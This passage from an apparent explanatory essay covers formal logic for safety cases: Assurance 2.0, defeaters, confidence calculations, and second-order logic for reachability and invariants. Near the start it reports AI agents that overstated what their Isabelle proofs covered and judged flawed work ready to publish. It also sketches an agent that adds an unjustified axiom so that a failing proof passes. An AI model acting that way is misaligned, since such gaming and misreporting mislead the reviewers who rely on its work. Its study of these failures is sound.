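Isabelle accepted the finished proofs, but the reviewers found that some of the theorems did not match the paper. In its first translation of the AI's proof, the agent proved the main results in an abstract setting but did not apply them to the algorithm's actual output. It also claimed to cover any order of processing the labels, but its definitions fixed one order. The reviewers pointed this out repeatedly, and the final version still has the problem. In the translation of the human's proof, the agent stated assumptions about a test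 before defining the test. Somebody could have derived a contradiction from those assumptions, although the agent had not.

The first AI agent simulated a peer review of its own paper and soon judged it good enough to publish, while the human reviewer was still finding logical errors. One theorem in the paper's first draft was trivially true because of a misplaced "there exists", much like the faulty requirement about Tokeneer's clock.

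Safety arguments may be easier to prove than this algorithm, but they are harder to translate. Kappelmann and colleagues started from mathematical proofs and were experts who could recognise a wrong theorem. A safety argument starts from sentences like "the system is acceptably safe". When Bloomfield had a language model translate single claims from real safety cases, about 13% of the translations lost or changed some of the meaning. A study of how much effort formalisation takes today would therefore need to time the people who check the translation as well as those who produce it.

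*Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives a reason for optimism about formal checking. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, but the theorem is short, so if a machine checks the proof, people only need to read the theorem. In a safety case, the final statement may be even shorter, as in `safe(system)`, but reading it tells a reviewer almost nothing. Mathematicians mostly share the same axioms, but each system's safety case has new ones, which the reviewer also has to read.

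Using AI to formalise arguments could even hide some mistakes. When a person formalises an argument and the proof fails, they may find the missing premise as a result. An AI agent told to complete the proof could instead add an axiom that fills the gap, such as one stating that fully specified training is valid. The proof would then succeed, and reviewers would find the mistake only if they read that axiom and asked whether it was true.

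## Can uncertain evidence and unforeseen objections be written into the logic?

An axiom that fills a gap in a proof can also make explicit what the argument needs. Graydon finds that most safety arguments go from the premise that the engineers have managed every hazard they identified to the conclusion that they have managed every hazard. Let I(h) mean that the engineers have identified hazard h, and M(h) that they have managed it. The premise, ∀h (I(h) → M(h)), does not entail the conclusion, ∀h M(h), but it does if the author adds ∀h I(h), the premise that the engineers have identified every hazard.

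The step is now deductive, but anyone who suspects that the engineers missed a hazard will doubt the new premise instead. Rushby (2020) argues in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that this is more than a trick. If the people writing a case may leave a step inductive, he says, they don't have to justify how close to deductive it is. A premise about the hazard analysis, however, needs its own evidence, such as the method the engineers used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked before.

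### Deduction with plausible premises

This way of arguing is called natural language deductivism. It treats an argument in ordinary language as an attempt at a deductive proof whose premises are plausible rather than certain, so the conclusion is only plausible too. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a criticism, because many everyday arguments do not work this way. Rushby thinks assurance cases should work this way, and he has proudly adopted the label.

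Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, make it the basis of their method, Assurance 2.0. Inside the argument, lower claims must entail the claim above them. At the bottom, evidence supports claims to some degree, and people decide whether that degree is enough. Authors build the argument from five kinds of block:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise.
- Substitution replaces a claim with a related one, such as a claim about a more detailed model.
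- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation derives a claim from the values in other claims.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence.

A block can also have a side-claim, which states what makes the step deductive. For a decomposition over hazards, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the argument considers them individually and in combination. If W is the side-claim, S the lower claims and C the claim above, the step has the form W → (S → C), which is equivalent to (W ∧ S) → C. In logic, the side-claim is therefore just one more premise, and the diagram shows it separately to help reviewers.

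The logic is very simple. The software treats each claim as a single unit and does not interpret its words, so checking validity mostly means checking that the blocks connect and that every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. Difficult reasoning, such as a proof that code meets its specification, happens elsewhere and enters the case as evidence. Each formula (W ∧ S) → C is therefore an axiom that people accept based on its written justification. Assurance 2.0 makes authors state their assumptions, but it does not use software to check whether the premises, which are written in English, entail the conclusion.

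### How much evidence is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about something measured from a claim about something useful. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage but 1.11 on the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended protecting the places with few holes, because planes hit there had not come back to be counted. It would have been a mistake to infer from these measurements the useful-sounding claim that armour should go on the fuselage.

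To judge whether evidence E justifies a useful claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the probability of C before and after seeing E. One measure, due to Keynes, is log(P(C|E) / P(C)), where P(C|E) is the probability of C given E. If an expert's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the measure is about 0.26 in base 10, which they call lukewarm. If it rises from 0.89 to 0.9, the measure is almost zero, because the expert already believed the claim and the evidence added little.

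But evidence can have a high weight and still leave a claim improbable. Suppose somebody draws a card and tells us only that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4, so Keynes' measure is about 1.11, more than four times the expert's score. Yet the card is probably not the ace of hearts, and anyone who accepted that it was could deduce that the card is red. Bloomfield and Rushby, who discuss this example, respond that evidence for a compound claim must support each part of it. Here the evidence supports "ace" but has no bearing on "hearts".

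Once the weight of evidence for a claim passes a threshold, the claim becomes a premise in the deductive part of the argument. People have to choose the threshold, which may differ between claims. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 needs several such thresholds and call for research on how to set them.

### Investigating defeaters

Good evidence can still mislead. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater because if Alice learned it, she would no longer be justified in her belief, even though the belief is true.

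Rushby takes from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, the idea that a justification should be indefeasible, meaning that no new information would make us withdraw the belief. Nobody can know that no such information exists, so in practice he requires that we cannot imagine any. Developers can also use this standard to decide when to stop looking for objections.

In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. The part it challenges and everything above it, up to the top claim, then count as unsupported. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the developers must change the argument or the system, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt if its risk is small enough. If the investigation refutes it, the claim regains its support, and the record of the investigation can remain for later reviewers. Small doubts can still add up, and Bloomfield and Rushby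 suggest a case might tolerate ten minor findings that people had to review by hand, but not a hundred.

A confirmed defeater normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false. For example, evidence that the brake tests used the wrong software undermines the claim that the brakes work, but it doesn't show that they fail. Even if a subclaim S is false, the claim C that it supports may still be true, because "not C" does not follow from "S implies C" and "not S". The assurance-case software applies these rules automatically, but people decide whether an objection affects the claim it points to.

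The obvious complaint is that nobody can anticipate every objection. Rushby discusses a version from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it or somebody is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no clear limit. He recommends listing the conditions, claiming explicitly that the list is sufficient, and giving evidence for that claim. He admits that the claim might be wrong, but prefers it to an inductive step because reviewers can see exactly where the author is prepared to be challenged.

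This is a good reason to write the premise down, but doing so doesn't make it easier to establish. "We have considered every serious objection" has the same form as "we have identified every hazard", and people may be wrong about it for the same reason. Rushby also says assurance depends on being able to know and list the possibilities. He thinks engineers can do this for conventional aircraft, whose designers make conservative choices to keep them predictable. Self-driving cars and software produced by machine learning are harder, and he suggests gathering some of the evidence for them while they are running.

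### Logics that withdraw conclusions

Another approach uses a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion, as in the s(CASP) programs described earlier. From "birds fly" and "Pip is a bird", we can infer that Pip flies. If somebody adds that Pip is a penguin and that penguins are an exception, the conclusion no longer follows, and there is no contradiction. A safety case could similarly assume by default that the hazard list is complete unless somebody reports a missing hazard.

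Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, decided against nonmonotonic logics, which are used to work out what to believe when premises conflict or have exceptions. Assurance 2.0 only needs to show which parts of a case are in dispute, since the developers have to settle the disputes before they finish. Rushby does recommend a more tolerant, inductive reading while a case is still being developed and has many gaps.

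The default about hazards would handle the discovery of H4 well, whereas that discovery made Rushby's axioms contradictory. Before the discovery, though, the program would have concluded that the list of hazards was complete. It can withdraw a conclusion after somebody raises an objection, but the developer may have released the system by then.

### Degrees of belief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, expresses uncertainty in numbers. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to 1, and a base rate a, the probability one would assume before seeing any evidence. The expected probability that the claim is true is b + a × u.

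With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, belief is b = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is d = s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is u = 2/(r + s + 2). These values can distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. With no observations, u is 1. With a thousand observations on each side, u is about 0.001. If the base rate is 0.5, the expected probability is 0.5 in both cases, but it is supported by observations only in the second.

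Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, applied subjective logic to a neural network that recognises traffic signs. The top claim is that the network meets its safety requirement, which is not to miss construction signs. Its support consists of three opinions:

- **Performance when the assumptions hold:** the network recognised 500 of 510 construction signs, which gives a belief of 0.977, a disbelief of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.004.
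- **The assumptions themselves:** the camera works properly in the specified conditions. No measurements were available, so the researchers converted the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into 0.874, 0.051 and 0.075.
- **Resilience when the assumptions fail:** nobody had any information about this, so its uncertainty was 1.

A deduction formula combined the three into an opinion about the top claim, with belief 0.89, disbelief 0.018 and uncertainty 0.092. Herd and colleagues report an expected probability of 98%, with a lower confidence bound of about 90%.

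The 98% depends heavily on the base rate. With the usual base rate of 0.5, the expected probability would be 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.092, or about 94%. Getting 98% requires a base rate of about 0.98, which amounts to assuming that the system would nearly always cope when its assumptions failed, although nobody had any information about that. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes.

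Graydon and Holloway had found similar problems in twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, including five based on Bayesian networks and five on belief functions or similar ideas. By varying the examples published with the methods, they showed that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods fail because they use probability to test whether an argument is sound as well as how strong it is. Their own method calculates probabilities only after reviewers have accepted the argument as sound. In 2024 they had not yet tried it on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

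### Adding up the doubts

A conclusion can be too uncertain to accept even when each of its premises is acceptable on its own. Suppose an argument has ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.95. The "product" method multiplies these probabilities, which gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the threshold for accepting a premise is 0.95, all ten pass, although there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false.

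The "sum of doubts" method adds the doubts instead, where the doubt in a claim is 1 minus its probability. Here, ten doubts of 0.05 add up to 0.50, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.50. This bound holds because a valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the sum of the doubts.

This lower bound holds however the premises are related, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming independence. If no two premises can be false together, the probability that all ten are true is exactly 0.50. If they are independent, it is 0.60, and if they are always true or false together, it is 0.95. The system may also be safe even if a premise is false, so the probability that it is safe can be higher than any of these figures.

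Bloomfield and Rushby justify the product differently, arguing that reviewers judge each claim as though the rest of the argument were true, so the figure for a lower claim S is its probability given the side-claim W. Multiplying P(W) by P(S|W) gives the probability that both are true, even if they are not independent. But the figure for W must not also assume S. If S and W are always true or false together and each has a probability of 0.9, each is certain given the other, so multiplying the two conditional probabilities would give 1 instead of 0.9.

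Both methods also give a higher result when a premise is left out. Deleting one of the ten premises raises the product from 0.60 to 0.63. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the remaining nine will no longer entail the conclusion, unless the tenth was redundant, so the author must repair the argument. They are right, but a person has to notice the gap, because the software does not interpret the claims. They advise using the results to compare arguments and put little weight on the absolute values.

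### A test on an AI cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. That part supports the claim discussed earlier, that the developer would take the AI system offline within seven days of a new type of attack. It needs seven probabilities: three for the lower claims given their evidence, three for the side-claims about that evidence, and one for the side-claim that the activities happen in sequence without delay. The researchers invented values to illustrate the calculation.

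| Lower claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The remaining side-claim was given a probability of 0.8. Multiplying it by the three products gives about 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the sum of doubts provides no guarantee.

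They then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the seven-day claim. If all seven probabilities are equal, each has to be about 99.3%, whichever method one uses. A complete safety case would have many more premises, and with a hundred equally probable ones, each would need a probability of about 99.95%.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that experts could justify such figures for claims about future cyberattacks. They expect that the calculated confidence in a complete case could easily fall to zero, and they agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are mainly useful for comparisons. For example, two defeaters in the fragment are that attackers have gone undetected for weeks in the past and that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. With the invented numbers, refuting the first would raise the overall figure from 0.17 to 0.25, but refuting the second would raise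 it only to 0.20. A developer might therefore investigate detection first, although this ranking depends on guesses about how much each refutation would help.

They also had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate probabilities. This may make estimates easier to reproduce, but a reproducible estimate can be wrong. They still recommend techniques like Assurance 2.0 as AI systems become more dangerous, because searching systematically for weak points improves the case. They think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks.

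They also suggest putting the probability inside the claim. "Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" could become "the probability of losses above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage". Engineers could then support the figure with models specific to the system, rather than with a general formula for combining doubts.

### What the axioms of probability settle

The rules for calculating with uncertainty can be written as axioms. Bloomfield and Rushby expect confidence figures to obey Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard axioms of probability. Probabilities are never negative, a certainty has probability 1, and if several claims exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. The sum-of-doubts rule follows from these axioms. If an author adds ten axioms, each giving a premise a probability of at least 0.95, a proof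 assistant can check the derivation that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.50.

The same derivation works if the author writes 0.9999 instead of 0.95, and it then guarantees 0.999. Kolmogorov's axioms rule out some mistakes, such as giving "H1 and H2 are under control" a higher probability than "H1 is under control". But one reviewer can put the chance that the hazard list is complete at 0.5 and another at 0.99 without either breaking an axiom. These probabilities are premises about the world, so they need evidence just as the original claims did.

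Probability allows a conclusion to change with new evidence. The statements "given the tests, the system is safe with probability 0.95" and "given the tests and hazard H4, it is safe with probability 0.1" are consistent, so both can be axioms from the start. When the engineers discover H4, they use the second statement and do not have to withdraw the first. This works only if the author thought of H4 beforehand, because otherwise the formal language has no symbol for it.

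An author can cover unlisted hazards with a single claim that at least one serious hazard is missing from the list, and give that claim a probability of, say, 0.02. This brings unforeseen hazards into the logic, but the author must still defend the 0.02. A long record with similar systems helps. For example, Rushby notes that, as far as he knows, no civil aircraft has suffered a catastrophic failure caused by software assured to the highest level of the aviation standard DO-178.

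Frontier AI has no comparable record, and Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with the cyber-misuse case. The case relies on monitoring to catch novel attacks, but the monitoring might not recognise one. Assurance 2.0 allows such a doubt to remain only if someone assesses its risk, including the attack's likelihood and potential harm. Experts cannot do this convincingly for a kind of attack that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience and arguing that it would be sufficient, but they do not develop that argument.

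## Which safety arguments use second-order reasoning?

The monitoring in the cyber-misuse case might miss an attack that nobody has imagined. A developer could avoid this problem by proving that no attack can succeed. That claim has to cover every way an attacker could react to what happens, which is harder to express than a claim about every hazard on a list. Stating this claim may require second-order logic, which has no complete proof system under its standard semantics. Most claims in a typical safety case do not need second-order logic.

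### Things and properties

First-order quantifiers range over individual things. Second-order quantifiers can also range over properties, relations and functions of those things. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a typical deductive claim from traditional engineering, which we can compare with a much bolder one:

- **First-order:** if all components are safe, the system is safe. In symbols, ∀x (C(x) → S(x)) → S(a).
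- **Second-order:** if all components have a property, whatever it is, the system has it too. In symbols, ∀X (∀x (C(x) → X(x)) → X(a)).

C(x) means that x is a component, S(x) means that x is safe, and a is the system. The first-order formula names one property, safety, where the second-order formula has a variable, X. The first-order claim may be true of a well-designed car, but the second-order claim is false of any car, because every component weighs less than the car and the car does not weigh less than itself.

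Frege introduced second-order logic in 1879, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019). Logicians usually treat a property as the set of individuals that have it. Under standard semantics, "for every X" covers every set of individuals, including sets that nobody has described.

Some ordinary sentences are second-order even though they mention no sets or properties. One example in *Second Order Logic* is the sentence that some critics admire only one another. A reviewer of a safety case might similarly ask whether some of its claims rely only on one another for support. The reviewer is asking whether such a group of claims exists, so the quantifier ranges over groups of claims.

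### Two other meanings of "second-order"

People sometimes call an argument about another argument "second-order". For example, Rushby suggests that formalising safety cases could lead to "metacases", or cases about cases. A metacase might claim that every premise of a safety case has a named reviewer. This claim is first-order, because it ranges over premises and treats each one as an individual. Barrett and colleagues use a rule that every inductive step must pass a threshold, which is also first-order because it ranges over steps.

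"Second-order" can also describe a probability of a probability. For example, an engineer might be 90% confident that a failure has a probability below one in a million per year. This claim is about numbers and does not quantify over properties. Fault-tolerant systems are a simpler case, where probability stays outside the logic. Engineers might prove that four computers keep an aircraft flying if at most one fails, then estimate the probability that no more than one will fail. Rushby recommends this separation because engineers must specify which failures the system tolerates in order to write the proof. Neither the proof nor the estimate has to quantify over properties.

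### Sorting typical claims

The table sorts seven claims by what their quantifiers range over when an author writes them in the most direct way.

| Claim | What the quantifier ranges over | Order |
|---|---|---|
| The system handles every hazard | Hazards | First |
| Only approved users can modify the model's parameters | Users | First |
| The system tolerates every combination of hazards | Sets of hazards | Second |
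| The system can never reach an unsafe state | Sets of states | Second |
| The shutdown procedure always finishes | Functions from states to numbers | Second |
| No strategy open to an attacker succeeds | Functions from situations to actions | Second |
| A vehicle that moves continuously past a point must be at that point at some moment | Sets of times | Second |

Whether a safety argument is first-order or second-order depends on what its author treats as an individual. Engineers could describe a hazard as a property of states, such as "the vehicle is moving and somebody is within a metre of it". A claim about every hazard would then quantify over properties, which makes it second-order. Rushby instead gives the hazards names and writes `FORALL h IN hset: handles(system, h)`, where `hset` is one particular set and `h` is an individual hazard. He describes his example as first-order logic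 with set theory, even though he checked it in PVS, whose logic is higher-order. He also cites a similar exercise by Basir and colleagues in pure first-order logic.

Even a first-order claim can be hard for a machine to check, because no program can decide for every first-order formula whether it is valid. Rushby observes, however, that useful fragments of first-order logic are decidable, and that his example uses quantifiers only in elementary ways that are easy to automate.

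The claim about combinations covers a gap in the control-system case, which considers H1, H2 and H3 separately. A combination is a set of hazards, so a claim about every combination is second-order. But three hazards have only four combinations of two or more, and an author can write a first-order claim about each. Twenty hazards have more than a million combinations, which is too many to write claims about by hand, but the list is finite, so a program could generate it.

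### Why first-order logic cannot define reachability

The kind of software that Rushby suggests for ruling out H1 works with a transition system, which consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation R between states. R(x, y) means that the system can go from x to y in one step. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) explains that a state is reachable if a finite sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state.

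First-order logic can express any fixed number of steps. For example, ∃x (R(s, x) ∧ R(x, t)) means that the system can get from s to t in two steps. Covering every number of steps this way would require an infinitely long formula ("s is t, or one step leads from s to t, or two steps do", and so on), but a formula has to be finite.

The University of Warwick's *Expressiveness of predicate logic* uses the compactness theorem to prove that no finite first-order formula can express the same thing. According to this theorem, if every finite selection from a set of first-order formulas can be true together, then all of them can. This is because if the whole set were contradictory, the completeness of first-order logic would guarantee a proof of the contradiction. A proof is finite, so it would use only finitely many of the formulas, and those would already contradict each other.

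The proof about reachability takes five steps.

1. Suppose that a first-order formula Φ, which uses only R and the equals sign, is true exactly when the system can get from s to t.
2. For each number n, write a first-order formula meaning that no path of exactly n steps leads from s to t.
3. Take Φ and any finite selection of the "no path" formulas. They can be true together. If the selection goes up to 100 steps, for instance, they are all true of a system whose only path from s to t has 101 steps.
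4. By compactness, Φ and all the "no path" formulas can be true together.
5. The system could then get from s to t, but not in 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps or any other number. This is impossible, so Φ cannot exist.

The same limit affects databases. Given a table of parents and children, the classical relational query language can find a person's grandparents or great-grandparents, but no single query can find all their ancestors. Oracle's database software adds a "connect by" feature for such queries.

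If the number of states has a known limit, a finite formula is enough. A controller with four states can get to any reachable state within three steps, because a longer path would visit some state twice. But a single 64-bit number in memory can take about 18 billion billion values, so the formula could be far too long to write.

Second-order logic has a short definition of reachability, which *FOL Transitive Closures* attributes to Frege and Dedekind. Call a set of states closed if no single step leads out of it. The system can get from s to t exactly when t belongs to every closed set that contains s:

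∀X ((X(s) ∧ ∀x ∀y (X(x) ∧ R(x, y) → X(y))) → X(t))

This works because any closed set that contains s must also contain every state one step from s, then every state two steps from s, and so on, so it contains every reachable state. The set of reachable states is itself closed and contains s, so a state that belongs to every closed set containing s must be reachable.

To prove that a system cannot reach t from s, we need only one closed set that contains s and excludes t. *Safety Verification and Refutation by k-invariants and k-induction (extended version)* (2015) expresses program safety this way, with a second-order "there exists".

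### A counter that never reaches 7

Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, and that 7 is an unsafe value. The counter is safe if some set of whole numbers contains 0, is closed under adding 2, and excludes 7:

∃X (X(0) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → X(x + 2)) ∧ ¬X(7))

The even numbers are such a set. Let E(x) mean that x is even, or in symbols ∃y (x = y + y), where y is a whole number. This definition is first-order, and so are the three remaining checks:

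- **Start:** 0 is even, because 0 = 0 + 0.
- **Step:** if x is even, so is x + 2. If x = y + y, then x + 2 = (y + 1) + (y + 1).
- **Safety:** 7 is not even. If y is 3 or less, y + y is at most 6, and if y is 4 or more, y + y is at least 8.

*Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) calls these checks initiation, consecution and safety, and calls a formula that passes all three a safe inductive invariant. The proofs about Tokeneer's door followed the same pattern, with a statement about fingerprints and certificates instead of "is even".

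The complete derivation has seven lines.

1. E(0). From the start check.
2. ∀x (E(x) → E(x + 2)). From the step check.
3. ¬E(7). From the safety check.
4. Suppose the counter can reach 7. Then every set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 2 also contains 7, by the definition of reachability.
5. If the even numbers contain 0 and are closed under adding 2, they contain 7. From line 4, with E in place of X.
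6. E(7). From lines 1, 2 and 5.
7. The counter cannot reach 7. Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 4 is false.

The proof uses a second-order rule only at line 5, where it replaces the variable X with "is even". A verification tool can avoid this step by taking a set as input and running the three first-order checks on it. *Inferring Inductive Invariants from Phase Structures* (2019) uses this method. It relies on the general fact that if a formula passes the three checks, every reachable state is safe.

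Finding a suitable set can be difficult. "Every number except 7" contains 0 and excludes 7, but it fails the step check because it contains 5, and 5 + 2 = 7. The counter never reaches 5, but the check covers every number in the set. "Every number except 1, 3, 5 and 7" passes all three checks, even though it contains 9, which the counter also never reaches. An invariant can include unreachable states as long as none of them is unsafe and no step leads out of the set.

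The set of states a real program can reach is easy to define, but a formula describing it is often hard to compute. Software can sometimes search for a simpler set instead. *Second-Order Propositional Satisfiability* (2014) studies a restricted kind of second-order logic in which an algorithm can always determine whether a suitable set exists, although the search may take exponential time. Some claims with second-order quantifiers can therefore be checked automatically.

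The paper also covers claims that a procedure finishes. For these claims, the author looks for a function instead of a set. Suppose a shutdown procedure closes one valve at each step until none is open. The number of open valves is a whole number that falls at every step, so the procedure must finish. The claim that some function falls at every step is second-order, but once the author has named the function, the remaining checks are first-order.

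### Strategies and opponents

A strategy assigns an action to each situation, so it is a function. With three situations and four possible actions in each, there are 4³ = 64 strategies, which a program could check one by one. Someone trying to manipulate a chatbot can base each message on the whole conversation so far, and conversations have no fixed maximum length. "No strategy succeeds" is then a claim about all of infinitely many functions, so naming one function does not prove it.

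An invariant can sometimes cover every strategy at once. Suppose the counter starts at 0 and an opponent chooses at each step whether to add 2, 4 or 10. The opponent has infinitely many strategies, but every choice keeps the counter even, so no strategy can reach 7. If the opponent can also add 3, the counter can go from 0 to 4 to 7. The proof therefore depends on the axiom that lists what the opponent can do, and an unforeseen attack may be missing from that list.

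*Safety Cases* (2024) describes an even wider-ranging claim, that an AI system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome "in any realistic setting". The claim would have to hold even if somebody put the system on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To support it, a red team, which looks for ways to make the system do harm, identifies dangerous strategies. The team then designs simpler tasks that the system would need to be able to do to carry out those strategies. If the system fails the tasks even after training intended to bring out the relevant abilities, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the strategies.

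The claim about the red team's strategies is first-order, because each strategy on the list can be a named individual. But the developer also needs the premise that the list covers every strategy that matters, which raises the same difficulty as a list of hazards.

An author can also restrict the claim to strategies that a computer program could carry out. A program is a finite text, so we can number all programs and quantify over the numbers. Security claims offer a similar choice. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) points out that some security policies, such as secure information flow, cannot be expressed as properties of single runs of a system. To detect a leak, we may need to compare two runs with different secrets and see whether an outsider would notice a difference. A run is a function from times to states, so "for any two runs" is second-order if the author treats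 states as the individuals, but first-order if the author treats runs as the individuals.

### Whole numbers and continuous motion

Mathematical induction also has a second-order form. If 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it:

∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀n (X(n) → X(n + 1))) → ∀n X(n))

Induction shows why an invariant works. The system starts in a given set of states, and if it is in that set after n steps, it is still there after n + 1, so it never leaves. Second-order arithmetic states induction as a single axiom covering every set of numbers, while first-order arithmetic uses a separate axiom for each formula. The first-order axioms are enough for "the counter is even after n steps", which has a formula, but they don't cover a set that no formula describes. The difference matters more for defining the whole numbers. The second-order axiom, together with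 two simple ones about adding 1, describes their structure exactly. No set of first-order axioms can do this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Models of moving vehicles usually use real numbers, which have a second-order axiom called completeness. It requires every non-empty set of real numbers that has an upper bound to have a least upper bound. Suppose a vehicle has travelled t² metres after t seconds, and there is a wall 2 metres ahead of where it started. The model puts the vehicle at 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two, so it must have hit the wall in between. But if times could only be fractions, the vehicle would never be exactly 2 metres from the start, because the square root of 2 is not a fraction. Completeness guarantees that there is a moment when the vehicle reaches the wall, which is the least upper bound of the times when it is still in front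 of the wall.

This vehicle's position is a polynomial, so the argument about it does not need the full axiom. The first-order theory of real closed fields, which covers adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, already guarantees a square root of 2. The theory is also decidable, so a program can determine whether any statement in its language is true. An argument about every possible continuous movement, however, ranges over functions and may need completeness for sets that no first-order formula describes.

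### A similar worry about AI verification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can verify the safety of AGI in general. Part of his argument uses the incompleteness of second-order logic. He says that anyone choosing a logic faces a dilemma, because first-order logic has a sound and complete calculus but cannot describe the whole numbers exactly, while second-order logic can describe them but has no such calculus.

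He also claims, mistakenly, that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Peano arithmetic is usually a first-order theory, with a separate induction axiom for each formula. He is right that those axioms also have unintended models, but his counter-example matters little for a proof like the one about the counter, which uses only facts that hold in all of those models.

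Incompleteness may leave some safe systems without a proof of safety, but it does not make them unsafe. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes safety from trust, noting that a system could be safe even if existing tools cannot establish it. The algorithm that Gumbau Mezquita rules out would have to give the right answer for every possible system, whereas a developer's safety case has to cover only one. He accepts that exhaustive search could check any particular finite system, though it might take far too long.

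## Why is there no complete set of axioms and rules for second-order logic?

Gödel proved in 1929 that a standard calculus can derive every conclusion that follows from first-order premises. This completeness theorem has no counterpart for second-order logic under standard semantics, where "for every X" covers every set of individuals.

### What the theorem says

A sentence is valid if it is true in every domain, whatever its nonlogical words mean. An argument with finitely many premises is valid exactly when the sentence "if all the premises hold, the conclusion holds" is valid, so we only need to consider sentences. Under standard semantics, no calculus for second-order logic can be sound (it derives only valid sentences), complete (it derives all of them) and checkable (a program can determine whether any given text is a derivation) at once.

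Any two of these properties are possible together. The usual second-order calculi are sound and checkable, and a calculus that derives every sentence is complete and checkable. *Undecidability, Incompleteness, and Completeness of Second-Order Logic in Coq* (Koch and Kirst, 2022) gives a sound and complete "system" that simply permits every conclusion that follows from the premises. Every derivation in it is one step long, but no program can tell which steps are permitted, so a machine could not use it to check a safety argument.

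If a calculus is checkable, a program can list everything the calculus derives. The program goes through all finite texts, starting with the shortest, tests whether each one is a derivation, and prints the last line of each one that is. With a complete first-order calculus, this program eventually prints every valid first-order sentence. For second-order logic, no program can print all the valid sentences and nothing else.

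### Describing the whole numbers

The proof starts from second-order Peano arithmetic, or PA2. Three axioms are enough, where x′ means x + 1:

1. ∀x ¬(x′ = 0). Zero does not come after any number.
2. ∀x ∀y (x′ = y′ → x = y). Different numbers have different successors.
3. ∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → X(x′))) → ∀x X(x)). This is the induction axiom: any set that contains 0, and contains x′ whenever it contains x, contains everything.

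The Open Logic Project's *Metatheory of Second-order Logic*, a textbook chapter, begins with nine axioms, including some for addition and multiplication, but explains that three of them suffice because second-order logic can define these operations. For example, k + l = m if some function u starts at u(0) = k, goes up by one at each step and reaches u(l) = m. For 2 + 3, the function takes the values 2, 3, 4 and 5, so u(3) = 5.

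Anything that satisfies PA2 is a copy of the whole numbers, a result Koch and Kirst credit to Dedekind. The proof takes five steps.

1. Take any domain in which the three axioms are true. It contains 0, 0′, 0″ and so on.
2. These are all different. If 0‴ were the same as 0′, for instance, axiom 2 would make 0″ the same as 0, which axiom 1 forbids.
3. Let N be the set of all of them. N contains 0, and it contains x′ whenever it contains x.
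4. Axiom 3 applies to every set, so it applies to N. Everything in the domain is therefore in N.
5. Given two such domains, we can pair 0 with 0, 0′ with 0′ and so on. The pairing leaves nothing out and preserves successors, so the domains differ only in what their members are.

Logicians call two domains paired like this isomorphic, and they call a theory categorical if all its models are isomorphic.

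Step 4 requires standard semantics. Suppose the domain is the whole numbers followed by a separate chain …, a − 1, a, a + 1, … with no beginning or end. Axioms 1 and 2 are true of this domain. Under standard semantics, axiom 3, the induction axiom, is false, because the set {0, 1, 2, …} contains 0 and the successor of each of its members but not a. Under Henkin semantics, "every set" means every set in a given collection, which may leave out {0, 1, 2, …}, so axiom 3 can be true of a domain with extra chains. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) therefore objects that Dedekind's theorem is relevant only if we can rule out the Henkin reading. We could try to rule it out by defining "every set" in set theory, but if that set theory is first-order, it has unintended models too.

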